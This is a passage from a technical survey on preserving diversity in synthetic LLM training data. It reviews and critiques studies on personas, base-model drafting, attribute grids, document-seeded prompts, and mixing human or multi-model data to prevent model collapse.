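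They conclude that such prompts do not meaningfully increase variety in emails, but one of their own results contradicts this. Asking for several emails in one response lowered the similarity from 0.574 to 0.363, close to a base model's 0.350. All these scores share a weakness seen in the dispute over the "Artificial Hivemind", where changing the prompt greatly raised embedding diversity without clearly adding ideas.

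Showing earlier outputs also requires more computation as their number grows. If each of 1,000 problems is 100 tokens long and every prompt contains all the earlier ones, the model has to process about 50 million tokens of earlier problems. Asking for several items in one response avoids most of this computation, but separate responses can still repeat each other. Generating items together may also encourage imitation within a response, as Chen and colleagues' batches of 16 arithmetic questions suggested.

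Verbalized sampling prompts a model for several answers and a probability for each. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of requesting five jokes about coffee with their probabilities, then drawing one joke according to those probabilities. The idea is that human raters prefer familiar text, so preference training makes a single answer too typical, while a list can bring out alternatives. However, the model writes the probabilities as part of its response, and they may not match how often it would give each answer. Using them to draw jokes can also narrow the data again, since a joke marked 35% would appear seven times as often as one marked 5%. A developer building a training set could instead keep all five jokes.

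Asking for probabilities may add little to the effect of asking for a list. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) had models produce up to 100 answers to simple questions and measured their coverage of the possible answers. Adding a request for probabilities to the ordinary list prompt raised coverage from 92.4% to 93.8% for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model but lowered it from 92.8% to 87.2% for GPT-4o. The original verbalized sampling prompt reached 89.3% and 77.6%, respectively. The test did not measure the value of the answers as training data.

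*Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) describes another prompting method, String Seed of Thought, which injects random strings into the prompt to give the model a source of variation.

### Drafting with a base model

BARE, short for Base-Refine, drafts with a base model, which hasn't had the later training that narrows a model's output. The base model sees three examples and writes a draft, then an instruction-tuned model corrects it and makes it more realistic without changing its theme. This split makes sense because base models write more varied but less reliable text. When Zhu and colleagues had Llama-3.1-70B write 500 messages, choosing one of 20 online discussion groups for each, the base version covered 19 groups and the tuned version 14.

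Refining preserved the variety of the drafts. For mathematics problems, the average similarity was 0.313 for the base model's drafts and 0.305 after refinement, compared with 0.421 for problems written by the tuned model. Zhu and colleagues then trained a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on 1,000 problems from each method and tested it on 500 GSM8K problems. Before training, the Llama model solved 21.8% of the test problems.

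| Who wrote the drafts | Who refined them | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|
| Tuned Llama | No one | 17.8% or 22.4% |
| Base Llama | No one | 22.4% |
| Tuned Llama | Tuned Llama | 25.4% |
| Base Llama | Tuned Llama | 29.8% |
| Tuned Llama | GPT-4o | 30.8% |
| Base Llama | GPT-4o | 35.8% |

The paper gives two different figures for unrefined problems from the tuned model. Its headline improvement of 101% is from the lower figure to 35.8%. From the higher figure, the improvement would be 60%. Much of either gain comes from GPT-4o's corrections. With the same refiner, starting from base drafts instead of tuned ones added 4.4 or 5.0 points. Each difference could be partly due to chance in a test of this size, but both favor base drafts.

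BARE did not always help. On the programming task, the base model copied phrases from its examples, so its drafts were less varied than the tuned model's. Refining them with the tuned 70-billion-parameter model gave 25.6% accuracy, against 26.0% for the tuned model alone. On the medical questions, drafts from the 70-billion-parameter base model led to 79% accuracy when the tuned Llama refined them and 63% when GPT-4o did, compared with 73% for the tuned Llama alone. Developers should therefore check that the base model writes more varied drafts for their task.

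BARE could have a further advantage in a training loop if the original base model wrote the drafts in every round, because the drafts would not become less varied as the trained model's output did. The refining model could still push the drafts towards its own style and discard unusual ones as mistakes. Zhu and colleagues tested only one round, so they did not measure whether the variety would last.

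## Starting generation from personas, attributes and documents

BARE changes which model writes the first draft. Developers can also keep the same model and add a different persona (a short description of a person), set of attributes or passage of text to each prompt. The model's most likely output then differs between prompts, even at a temperature of zero.

### Variety between prompts and within them

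The variety of such a dataset has two parts. If X is the prompt and Y is the output, then

H(Y) = H(Y | X) + I(X; Y),

where H(Y) is the Shannon entropy of all the outputs together, H(Y | X) is the average entropy of the outputs for a single prompt, and I(X; Y) is the mutual information, which measures how much the output depends on the prompt. Varied prompts mainly raise the last term. Because the order-1 effective number is the exponential of entropy, the two parts multiply.

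Suppose a developer uses eight personas equally often, and the model always writes the same mathematics problem for a given persona. If all eight problems are different, the effective number is 1 × 8 = 8. If four personas share one problem and the other four each have a different one, it is 1 × 4 = 4. In both cases, the model still writes only one problem per persona, and its response to a request without a persona is unchanged.

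Training on a dataset generated from personas may not make a model's answers to the same instruction more varied. Developers usually use personas to write instructions, then leave the personas out of the training examples. If each instruction appears once with one response, the dataset contains no alternative answers for the model to learn from. A developer who wants more varied answers could have several personas respond to the same instruction and train on all the responses without mentioning the personas.

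### Persona Hub and Tülu 3

In *Scaling Synthetic Data Creation with 1,000,000,000 Personas*, Ge, Chan and colleagues (2024) describe how they built Persona Hub, a collection of personas. They gave a language model passages from the web and asked who would be likely to read, write, like or dislike each one. For example, the model inferred a paediatric nurse from a guideline on giving injections to children. Web text seldom reveals some people, such as children, so the researchers also asked the model who was close to each persona. From the nurse, it inferred a chronically ill child and a medical supplier. They repeated this step six times, based on the theory of six degrees of separation. They then removed personas with a similarity above 0.9, first by shared words and then by embeddings, which left 1,015,863,523.

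The persona goes into an ordinary request, such as "Create a math problem with the following persona". A moving-company driver led to a question about refuelling a truck, a chemist to one about the decay of a compound, and a musician to one about the period of two combined sound waves. These problems need different mathematics, but sometimes the persona changes only the story. A request for a geometry problem with a linguist interested in social interaction led to one about the spacing of eight people around a table, and the mathematics would be the same if they were eight chess players.

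Ge and colleagues claim that their personas can ensure diversity even among a billion items. To test this, they took 100 pairs of personas at each of several levels of similarity and had a model write one problem per persona. More similar personas gave more similar problems, but the problems were less alike than the personas. At a persona similarity of 0.9, most pairs of problems scored between 0.6 and 0.75. Similarity rose when every problem had to involve finance and probability. The test supports the claim only weakly, because repetition in a huge dataset depends on each item's closest neighbour, which a sample of pairs does not measure. An embedding may also place two problems far apart when they differ only in their story.

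They also had GPT-4 write 1.09 million math problems from personas. Qwen2-7B, trained on nearly all of them, solved 64.9% of the MATH test, compared with 49.6% for Qwen's own instruction-tuned version. Two experts found only 7 invalid problems in a sample of 200. But GPT-4o wrote the solutions, and the paper doesn't compare the results with training on a million problems written without personas, so it's unknown how much the personas contributed.

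*Tulu 3* (2024), an open training recipe from the Allen Institute for AI, used about 250,000 of these personas. GPT-4o used them to write about 220,000 mathematics problems, 35,000 programming problems and 30,000 instructions with checkable requirements, such as a fixed number of paragraphs. These made up 30% of the prompts for supervised fine-tuning. The 8-billion-parameter model's average score fell from 60.1 to 58.6 when these prompts were left out.

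Most of that drop came from IFEval, where the score fell from 72.8 to 53.6. This is unsurprising, since the persona instructions cover the same 25 types of requirement as the test. The developers report that the GSM8K score also fell, but in their table it rose slightly, from 76.2 to 76.8. They removed the examples and did not replace them with ones written without personas. The experiment therefore shows that practice on these tasks helps, but gives little information about the personas themselves.

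### Testing whether personas add variety

Kambhatla, Shaib and Govindarajan (2025), in *Measuring diversity of synthetic prompts and data generated with fine-grained persona prompting*, compared instructions from personas with instructions written by people. Lower values mean more variety in every column except n-gram diversity:

| Instructions | Compression ratio | Compression ratio of word types | N-gram diversity | Repetition of long phrases | Similarity by a language model |
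|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolly (human) | 2.58 | 5.84 | 2.33 | 2.95 | 0.55 |
| No Robots (human) | 2.47 | 5.13 | 2.44 | 4.10 | 0.54 |
| Persona Hub | 2.84 | 6.21 | 2.00 | 5.73 | 0.60 |
| Tülu 3 | 3.20 | 6.30 | 1.51 | 6.96 | 0.59 |

Both persona datasets did worse than both human datasets on all five measures in the table. Personas therefore did not make the wording of generated instructions as varied as human wording. The comparison is somewhat unfair to Tülu 3, whose developers built its instructions from 33 hand-written examples of checkable requirements, so phrases about paragraph counts recur by design. Personas could still be an improvement on plain prompts, because the comparison doesn't include instructions that the same model wrote without them.

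A second experiment did compare personas with plain prompts. Kambhatla and colleagues had four models answer 100 creative-writing prompts, with no persona, with a detailed one from Persona Hub, or with only its first clause. A detailed persona might be a PR manager with insights into press releases for influencers, and the short version just "a PR manager". In some runs, the prompt also limited the answer to about the length of a person's answer. The table gives the compression ratio, which was 2.51 for the human answers:

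| Model | No persona | Detailed persona | Short persona | Length limit only | Detailed persona and length limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 1 billion parameters | 2.74 | 2.62 | 2.61 | 2.56 | 2.47 |
| Llama, 8 billion | 2.77 | 2.63 | 2.64 | 2.52 | 2.47 |
| Llama, 70 billion | 2.77 | 2.71 | 2.71 | 2.57 | 2.51 |
| DeepSeek-V3, 685 billion | 2.36 | 2.27 | 2.30 | 2.29 | 2.20 |

The short personas worked about as well as the detailed ones. For the Llama models, a length limit alone helped more than a persona alone, though part of that gain may just reflect the shorter texts.

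Kambhatla and colleagues found that personas increased variety even in the two smallest models they tested, and increased it least in the 70-billion-parameter model. These results contradict their conclusion that personas increase variety only in larger models. The conclusion fits better with their measure of how often long phrases recur across a model's answers. With personas, all three Llama models repeated more long phrases, and only DeepSeek-V3 repeated fewer. Personas may also introduce new stock phrases, such as "As a PR manager".

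The printed examples also show that a persona can have little effect on the content. When asked for day trips from San Francisco, the largest Llama model recommended Palm Springs, which is hundreds of miles away, whether it was given the detailed persona, the short one or none.

### Why other studies find larger gains

Kambhatla and colleagues calculated each score over answers to 100 different prompts. Those prompts already made the answers differ, so personas could add little. Their effect should be larger when a model answers one prompt many times.

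In *Breaking Homogeneity*, Moon, Cho and colleagues (2026) had the 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4 write 50 answers to each open-ended query in a set drawn from Jiang and colleagues' *Artificial Hivemind* collection. Random personas lowered the average similarity of the answers from 0.946 to 0.864 and raised the Vendi Score from 1.39 to 2.17. Personas chosen by a search for unusual descriptions, far from their neighbours in embedding space, lowered similarity to 0.798 and raised the Vendi Score to 2.81.

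With the unusual personas, answers from different personas were on average 0.126 further apart than answers from the same persona. The average distance over all pairs was 0.202, so answers from the same persona must have been at least 0.076 apart on average, compared with 0.054 for answers without a persona. A persona can therefore also make the answers to a single prompt somewhat more varied.

In another task from the same paper, which asked for unusual uses of everyday objects, a prompt designed to encourage creativity increased diversity more than personas did. The unusual personas raised the diversity score from 1.42 to 2.53, while the creativity prompt alone raised it to about 5.2. Combining the two raised it to 6.11, but the ideas' rated usefulness fell from 4.3 to 3.4.

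The design of the personas and the choice of baseline also matter. *Beyond Static Benchmarks* (Lee, Shin and colleagues, 2026) reports that personas improved every measure of variety in comments for testing content-moderation tools, although one of the twelve results in its main table went the other way. The plain prompts contained only a discussion thread, while the personas also specified how the person should take part in it. Such instructions change a comment much more directly than a job title does.

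*PersonaHate* (2026) compares persona-based test data for hate-speech detectors with data from fixed templates. The persona data was more varied for 32 of 34 groups. But the diversity of the template data ranged from 0.37 to 0.76 depending on which model wrote it, while the persona data stayed between 0.45 and 0.58. The choice of baseline model could therefore make the same personas look like a large improvement or a loss in diversity.

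### Choosing personas for coverage

A set of personas that mirrors a real population contains few unusual people. *Persona Generators* (Paglieri, Cross and colleagues, 2026) aims for coverage instead, so that rare combinations of traits appear as readily as common ones. Its generator receives a context, such as the customers of food delivery apps in London, and a few axes, such as budget and diet. It assigns each persona a position on every axis, then expands those positions into a full description.

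The researchers improved the generator's code over 500 iterations using AlphaEvolve, a system that has a language model repeatedly edit a program and keeps the best versions. To score each version, a model answered questionnaires as each of 25 personas, and a program measured how well the answers covered the space of possible ones. Most of the best versions used quasi-random sampling, which spreads points more evenly than ordinary random draws. The language model then only had to describe a person at each point.

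On ten new questionnaires, the best generator scored 0.82 for coverage, compared with 0.73 for the best alternative. On a standard personality test, 100 of its personas covered 63% of the range of real people's answers. Personas based on US demographics covered 52%, and a separate group of real people covered 91%. Three judging models rated between 0.8% and 7% of the generated personas as implausible. One of these personas was a medical student with the financial skills of a hedge fund manager.

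Most of these tests measure what the personas report about themselves. Two personas at opposite ends of a budget scale might still ask for the same recipe. In a more practical test that simulated a relocation assistant, the new personas exposed 79% of the problems found by any method, compared with 54% for the US-based personas. Paglieri and colleagues did not train a model on the output. A language model proposed the axes, so the generator cannot deliberately cover a trait that this model overlooks.

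### Attribute grids and topic trees

An attribute grid applies the same idea directly to the instructions. The developer lists values for several attributes, and a program picks a combination for each prompt. 20 topics, 10 kinds of task, 5 levels of difficulty, 5 audiences and 4 lengths give 20,000 combinations. A topic tree lengthens the list of topics. If a model names 10 fields, then 10 branches of each field and 10 subjects in each branch, the developer gets 1,000 subjects from 111 requests.

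If a program assigns the values, the model can't neglect some of them, as the tuned Llama did with six of the 20 discussion groups in the BARE experiments. The number of combinations overstates the variety, because changing one attribute may hardly change the text. In *Fine-T2I*, most of the prompts built from such combinations were removed as near-duplicates. A tree written by a model is also limited to the subjects the model generates. Ge and colleagues add that listing every subject at every level of detail is possible only in a narrow field such as mathematics.

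Many combinations of attributes make no sense, such as a sonnet with unit tests or a seven-year-old surgeon. Suppose the values of any two attributes clash 10% of the time, independently of other pairs. Five attributes form 10 pairs, so 35% of the combinations (0.9^10) have no clash, or about 7,000 of the 20,000. Ten attributes form 45 pairs, so fewer than 1% of the combinations have no clash.

Detailed personas therefore need a way to keep their attributes consistent. *MatrAIx* (2026), a collection of 8.3 billion personas with up to 1,290 attributes each, uses explicit rules about which values depend on each other and which are compatible. *Scaling Law in LLM Simulated Personality* (2025) draws age, education, occupation and income together from census data, then has a model fill in the details. This gives realistic combinations, but unusual people remain as rare as they are in the census.

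*DeepPersona* (2025) takes its attributes from thousands of real conversations with ChatGPT and adds them to each persona step by step, so that later details can fit earlier ones. It reports 32% higher coverage of attributes and 44% more distinctive profiles than previous methods. However, a model that chooses each detail to fit the others may choose stereotypical ones, for example by making nearly every nurse kind and tired.

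### Starting from real documents

Many methods get their diversity simply from a large seed dataset, as Havrilla and colleagues observe. Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *From REAL to SYNTHETIC*, use web pages for this purpose. They first selected 29,000 demanding instructions from human conversations with chatbots. For each one, they found a related web page and had a model invent a user who might have read it and a reason for asking. These served as examples for the reverse process:

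1. Take a new web page.
2. Have a model invent a user and a motive that fit the page.
3. Have the model write the instruction this user would give.
4. Discard instructions that meet fewer than three of seven criteria, such as being specific.
5. Group the rest by topic and keep the best in each group.

In one case, a page about a genetic test for thyroid cancer led to an imagined medical researcher who wanted help designing a diagnostic tool. The process produced SynthQuestions, a dataset of a million instructions. In samples of 10,000, it had a higher Vendi Score than any other synthetic dataset in the comparison.

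Zhu, Xu and colleagues also trained models on 100,000 instructions written with or without this process. The model trained on document-based instructions solved 58.3% of GSM8K problems, compared with 43.8% to 45.3% for models trained on instructions that a larger model had written from examples alone. With general web pages only, accuracy was 50.3%, so more than half of the gain came from including pages about mathematics and code. Leaving out those pages hardly mattered on a test of open-ended answers, where models trained on the document-based sets scored about 15.6, compared with 10.6 to 10.9 for the others. The experiment removed the document, the user and the motive together, so it does not show which of them helped.

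Developers can also combine personas and documents. *BhashaKritika* (2025), a project that generates text in Indian languages, pairs a persona with a document either at random or by similarity. Random pairs should give more unusual combinations, but they also reintroduce implausible ones.

These starting points differ in how much information they bring from outside the model:

| Starting point | What comes from outside | What the model adds |
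|---|---|---|
| Topic tree written by the model | Only the first request | The subjects and everything about them |
| Attribute grid written by a developer | The developer's lists | The facts, details and wording |
| Persona from Persona Hub | A hint of the web page behind it | The question and the knowledge it needs |
| Persona from census data | Realistic combinations of traits | Interests, questions and knowledge |
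| Web document | The subject and many facts | The user, the motive and the question |

A document can add far more information to a prompt than a persona can. Picking one of a billion personas takes about 30 yes-or-no choices, so it adds at most 30 bits. At the perplexity of 11 that Nakamura and colleagues measured for OLMo-2, each token carries about 3.5 bits, so a 500-token document adds roughly 1,700. Many of those bits are details of wording that don't affect the instruction, but the rest can include facts and problems that the model would not have come up with.

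This matters most if a developer repeats the loop. A model that has stopped writing about leases may also leave them out of a new topic tree. A stored persona of a landlord would bring the subject back only if the model could still generate questions about it, whereas a lease would supply the clauses. A fixed set of documents should therefore keep the range of topics wide, much as the human-written prompts did in Guo and colleagues' six rounds. This remains a prediction, because none of the studies of personas or documents described here ran for several rounds. It also applies only to the range of questions, not to the range of answers to each one.

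## Adding human-written data and output from other models

Developers can bring human writing into the prompts by using web documents. They can also add human writing, or text from other models, to the training data. There are four ways to do this, and papers often don't distinguish between them. In the table, each round generates as much text as the original human dataset contains.

| Practice | Human share of the training data | When a lost kind can return |
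|---|---|---|
| Keep the original human data, replace the generated data | Constant | If the original data contain it |
| Draw new human data each round | Constant | If people still write it |
| Accumulate all past data | Half after one round, 9% after ten | If any earlier data contain it |
| Add output from other models | Unchanged or lower | If another model still writes it |

The difference between keeping the original human data and drawing new human data is largest for very rare kinds of writing. If a kind makes up 0.1% of human writing, a sample of 1,000 human examples has a 37% chance of containing none of it. Reusing that sample never adds the missing kind, whereas the chance that ten separate samples of that size would all miss it is only about 1 in 22,000.

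### A floor under rare kinds

Suppose human examples make up a share a of the training data in every round, and a kind has a share h among them. The kind then makes up at least a·h of the training data, even if the filter rejects every example of it that the model writes. If the filter accepts the kind at w times the average rate, its share p changes by

next p = a·h + (1 − a)·w·p.

A kind of example might make up 20% of human data but pass the filter at half the average rate. In a mix with 10% human data, its share p would settle at 3.6%, the solution to p = 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.5 × p. Without human data, its share would halve every round and reach 0.02% after ten.

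This level rises to 8% when a quarter of the data is human-written, 13% with half and 17% with three quarters, which is still below the original 20%. The calculation assumes that the human examples bypass the filter. If they go through the same filter as the model's examples, this kind of example settles at 1.8% instead of 3.6%.

Ferbach and colleagues also proved a general result for loops that mix human data with outputs chosen from K candidates. Let λ be the number of synthetic examples per human example. If λ is below 1/(K − 1), the KL divergence of the model from the human data never exceeds

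−log(1 − λ(K − 1)).

With four candidates and one synthetic example for every five human ones, the limit is −log 0.4, or 0.92. Choosing one of four candidates can at most quadruple an output's probability, and the human data dilute that increase, so no output ever exceeds 2.5 times its share in the human data.

The theorem guarantees that the model stays near the human data, but not that it returns to it. Even a model that matched the human data exactly would move away in the next round, because the filter would still favour highly rated outputs. Ferbach and colleagues prove that, without a filter, a model can return to its best fit to the human data if it starts close enough to that fit and the fit is good.

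With four candidates, the condition on λ requires synthetic data to make up less than a quarter of the mix, so the theorem does not cover the example with 10% human data. The floor of a·h still applies there. In an experiment with two real pictures for every generated one, the image generator that had drifted towards some classes kept the proportions of all classes roughly equal. The average rating still rose before levelling off.

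### Replacing old data or accumulating it

Many well-known papers on model collapse assume that developers delete all earlier data after each round, which Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues consider unrealistic. *Collapse or Thrive* (Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) tested how much the results depend on this assumption. They fine-tuned Google's Gemma 2 models, with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters, on about 12,500 instruction-following examples and then on generated text. Loss on real data rose over the rounds when each model trained only on its predecessor's output, but stayed stable when each trained on the original data plus all earlier output.

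The language-model result may exaggerate the harm of replacement, because Liu and Han found that its pipeline used a shared random seed and a training set made up largely of copies. However, Kazdan and colleagues found the same contrast between replacement and accumulation in simple statistical models, which do not have that problem. For a bell curve, accumulation keeps the average variance from shrinking to zero, and it levels off at 84% of its original value even with ten samples per round.

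Training on accumulated data takes more compute, since the tenth model trains on about 125,000 examples. Kazdan and colleagues therefore tried a version that kept all the data but trained each model on a random sample of fixed size. Loss on real data was between the other two results and usually levelled off. By the tenth model, only about 1,250 of the 12,500 examples in such a sample would come from the original data.

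These experiments measured loss, had no quality filter and did not track rare kinds of text. The formula for p gives an idea of what a filter would do. The table follows the same kind, which starts at 20% and passes the filter at half the average rate:

| Round | Replace all data | Accumulate all data | 10% human data every round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 15% | 11% |
| 3 | 2.5% | 11% | 5.1% |
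| 10 | 0.02% | 6.7% | 3.6% |
| 100 | almost 0 | 2.2% | 3.6% |

Accumulation preserves the kind better for the first few dozen rounds, but the kind's share keeps falling as the original data become a smaller part of the total. This agrees with Qiao and colleagues' proof that selection can eventually remove all variety even if the developer deletes no data. Accumulation looks like the better choice for the handful of rounds that developers usually run, and it needs no new human writing.

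A model can also stop improving while its loss stays stable. Ott describes a theoretical result in which as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from generalising better as training data grow. This is consistent with stable loss, because error can stay within limits without ever falling to the level that human data alone would allow.

### How much human text a mix needs

In *AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability*, He, Xiang and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-2 for four rounds on 5,000 chest X-ray reports per round, with real reports making up 0%, 25%, 50% or 75% of the data. The final perplexity on real reports was 211.5, 8.2, 6.8 and 6.2, respectively, compared with about 5.4 for the first model. Using 25% real reports prevented most of the increase.

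Adding real reports did not preserve the vocabulary. The final model used 62 different words without real reports and only 43 with 25% real reports, down from several thousand at the start (the paper gives both 3,611 and 6,025). Evidently, a model can assign reasonable probabilities to human text without producing text that is similarly varied. Human data sets a minimum share for a rare kind of example in the training data, but sampling settings that favour likely words can still keep that kind out of the output.

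He and colleagues also tried selecting reports instead of drawing them at random, favouring generated reports that resembled real ones and real reports that were far from typical. With the real share still at 25%, the vocabulary rose to 93 words, a large relative gain but still a severe loss. Generating more text did not help much. When the synthetic dataset grew to 25,000 reports, the model used 84 words and its perplexity on real reports rose to 346.6.

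Generated X-ray images showed a similar gap between quality and variety. Mixing in real images improved image quality, but with 25% real images the patients' ages were no closer to the real distribution than with none. The distance from the real age distribution was 10.3 years with no real images, 10.5 with 25%, 8.6 with 50% and 7.6 with 75%.

Replacing just 10% of human-written fine-tuning examples with synthetic ones can raise a model's loss on human test data. Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in LLM-generated Data*, fine-tuned GPT-2 and two Llama models, with up to 8 billion parameters, on question answering and story completion. They kept each dataset at about 20,000 examples and found that loss rose as they replaced more of the human-written examples with synthetic ones.

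In that experiment, each added synthetic example replaces a human one, so two things change at once. In a second test, Zhu and colleagues kept about 2,000 human examples and added synthetic ones. More synthetic data now improved question answering, although the 1-billion-parameter model got worse once the synthetic share reached about 80%. Story completion still got worse as the synthetic share grew, even though the synthetic stories had more varied phrases than the human ones. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to the stories' distance from human writing, which suggests that more variety doesn't help when the added text is unlike what the model has to predict.

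Kazdan and colleagues found that the effect of synthetic data also depended on the amount of human data when they fine-tuned the smallest Gemma model on many mixtures of the two. With 1,024 human examples or fewer, adding roughly 1,000 synthetic ones reduced the loss. With more human examples, adding synthetic data almost always increased it. Both the number and the proportion of human examples mattered, so a recommended percentage is of little use without the size of the dataset. The threshold of 1,024 is probably specific to this task, since Zhu and colleagues still saw gains from adding synthetic data in question answering with 2,204 human examples.

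Du, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Model Behavior Under Synthetic Data Training*, report a more reassuring threshold, with little loss of accuracy up to 20% synthetic data and clear losses from 30%. The paper is not a reliable basis for a limit, because two of its tables give different mathematics scores, 19.3 and 23.8, for the same model after one round at 30% synthetic data. It also describes Self-Instruct as about 10% synthetic, although a model wrote nearly all of that dataset.

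### Whether these results apply to filtered instruction data

Most of these experiments used small models and text that nobody had checked for errors. Filtering the text would probably preserve accuracy better, and Kazdan and colleagues call their own experiments pessimistic because they did not account for data quality. But filtering might also reduce diversity further, because it keeps only some of the text.

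Loss on human text can rise even when every answer is right, and Singh and colleagues' model learned more from its own correct solutions than from human ones. A higher loss at 10% synthetic data is therefore little reason to avoid synthetic answers that have been checked.

Human data may also protect only some kinds of diversity. Varied human questions keep many topics in the training data, but directly protecting the diversity of answers to a single prompt would require several human answers to the same question. Similarly, when personas are used, several of them would need to answer the same question.

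R-Few provides the closest evidence from a filtered loop. Its questions stayed varied with a small sample of human examples, though these appeared in both the proposer's prompt and the solver's training data. A better test would be to run a filtered instruction loop for several rounds with different shares of human data and measure both accuracy and the diversity of correct answers, but nobody seems to have done this.

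### Using several models as sources

Other models are a cheaper source of variety than human writers. Schaffelder and Gatt (2026) compared the two in *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets*, using Dolly, a dataset of about 15,000 prompts with human-written responses. They trained instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 models on the human responses, on responses from one model, or on responses from four models. In the comparison below, the single source was the model being trained, and all four sources were of roughly similar size.

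The table shows the original model's perplexity on the trained model's responses. A low value means the trained model still writes much like the original.

| Who wrote the training responses | Llama, 8 billion parameters | Llama, 70 billion |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 1.30 | 1.20 |
| The model itself | 1.26 | 1.15 |
| Four models, including itself | 1.38 | 1.26 |
| People | 2.68 | 2.41 |

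Training each model on its own responses made it slightly more predictable, and using four sources reversed this. But for both models, the change from one source to four was less than a tenth of the change from one source to human responses. Perplexity is also an imperfect measure of variety, because strange or faulty responses raise it too. Both models predicted human-written answers better after training on four sources than before, which is better evidence for mixing.

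Schaffelder and Gatt say that their results do not isolate the effect of source diversity, since the four models also differ in style and safety training. The experiment covers only one round of training with human-written prompts, so it cannot show whether the benefit would last. Models trained on human responses tended to give lower-quality answers to harmful requests, at least according to a Llama model used as a judge. In a separate test, the same judge strongly preferred machine-written summaries to human ones.

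Perplexity also gives a rough idea of how much the models resemble each other, and that resemblance limits what mixing their outputs can add. The smaller Llama's median perplexity was 1.32 on its own responses, 2.60 on those of other models and 7.04 on human ones. These equal 0.4, 1.4 and 2.8 bits per token, so text from other models was about half as surprising to it as human text.

A simple calculation shows how similarity limits the gain. Suppose two responses from the same model always express the same idea, and two responses from different models do so with probability s. For M models used equally often, the order-2 effective number is

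M / (1 + (M − 1)s).

If s is 0.5, four models count as 1.6 and sixteen as 1.9, and the count can never exceed 2. Mixing models also only averages their output distributions. Parikh's 105 models named an oak in 95% of their answers, so a dataset with one answer from each would still be almost all oaks.

Hodel and West (2025), in *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, divided a fixed amount of Wikipedia text among 1, 2, 4 or 16 copies of a small model. In each of ten rounds, every copy trained on its share and generated continuations of a set of passages. The researchers then pooled and shuffled the output and divided it equally among the copies for the next round.

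The single model did best at first because it trained on all the data, but its perplexity on human text soon rose sharply. The sixteen models started out worse and improved over time. Averaged over all ten rounds, four models had the lowest perplexity for both OPT-125M and GPT-2. With a larger version of OPT, sixteen models did best. Replacing 10% of the generated data with human text in each round helped the single model most but barely changed which number of models worked best.

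Part of this advantage may come from training each model on a smaller amount of bad data, since each of sixteen models sees only a sixteenth of the pool. Hodel and West report that the amount of data does not fully explain the differences. Their measure of diversity is the number of models, all of which began as identical copies. They measured the models' perplexity on human text, and lower perplexity there does not show that the pooled output was more varied. In a test that combined different model families, the single model lost even its early advantage, which suggests that differences between models matter as well as the number of models.

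### The cost of human text and the problem of finding it

Keeping the original human data costs only storage and computing time, while collecting new human data costs far more. A developer who trains on 100,000 examples per round and wants 10% of them to be new human responses needs 10,000 new responses per round. At an illustrative price of $10 each, these cost $100,000. Output from other models costs much less, but it does not guarantee the same minimum level of diversity, because those models may have stopped producing the same rare kinds of examples.

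Editing human-written text is one way to get more training data from a limited supply. *How to Synthesize Text Data without Model Collapse?* (2024) proposes changing individual tokens in human-written text instead of generating whole new texts, and proves that this keeps the error below a fixed limit in a theoretical model. The edited texts should also keep most of the original range of topics, but they cannot add topics that the originals lack.

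New text that people submit or publish may not be human-written, as Schaeffer and Miranda's team suspected in their crowd-worker pilot. According to He et al., 31.5% of US hospitals used generative AI in clinical work in 2024, so newer medical records are no longer purely human-written.

Human data preserves rare kinds of text less well when it contains undetected model text. In the example with 10% human data, suppose half of the supposedly human text comes from models and contains the rare kind only as often as the loop's own output. The rare kind then settles at 2% instead of 3.6%.

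Transformer's *Synthetic data is more useful than you think* cites the researcher Pablo Villalobos, who expects existing filters for spam and low-quality pages to remove low-quality AI text as well. Such filters are less likely to catch fluent text that repeats common ideas, which is the main danger to diversity. Developers could use only text from before chatbots became common, but that text contains nothing about later events. For new text, they need records of how it was written. He et al. recommend permanently labeling AI-generated text in medical records so that developers can separate it from doctors' own notes before training.
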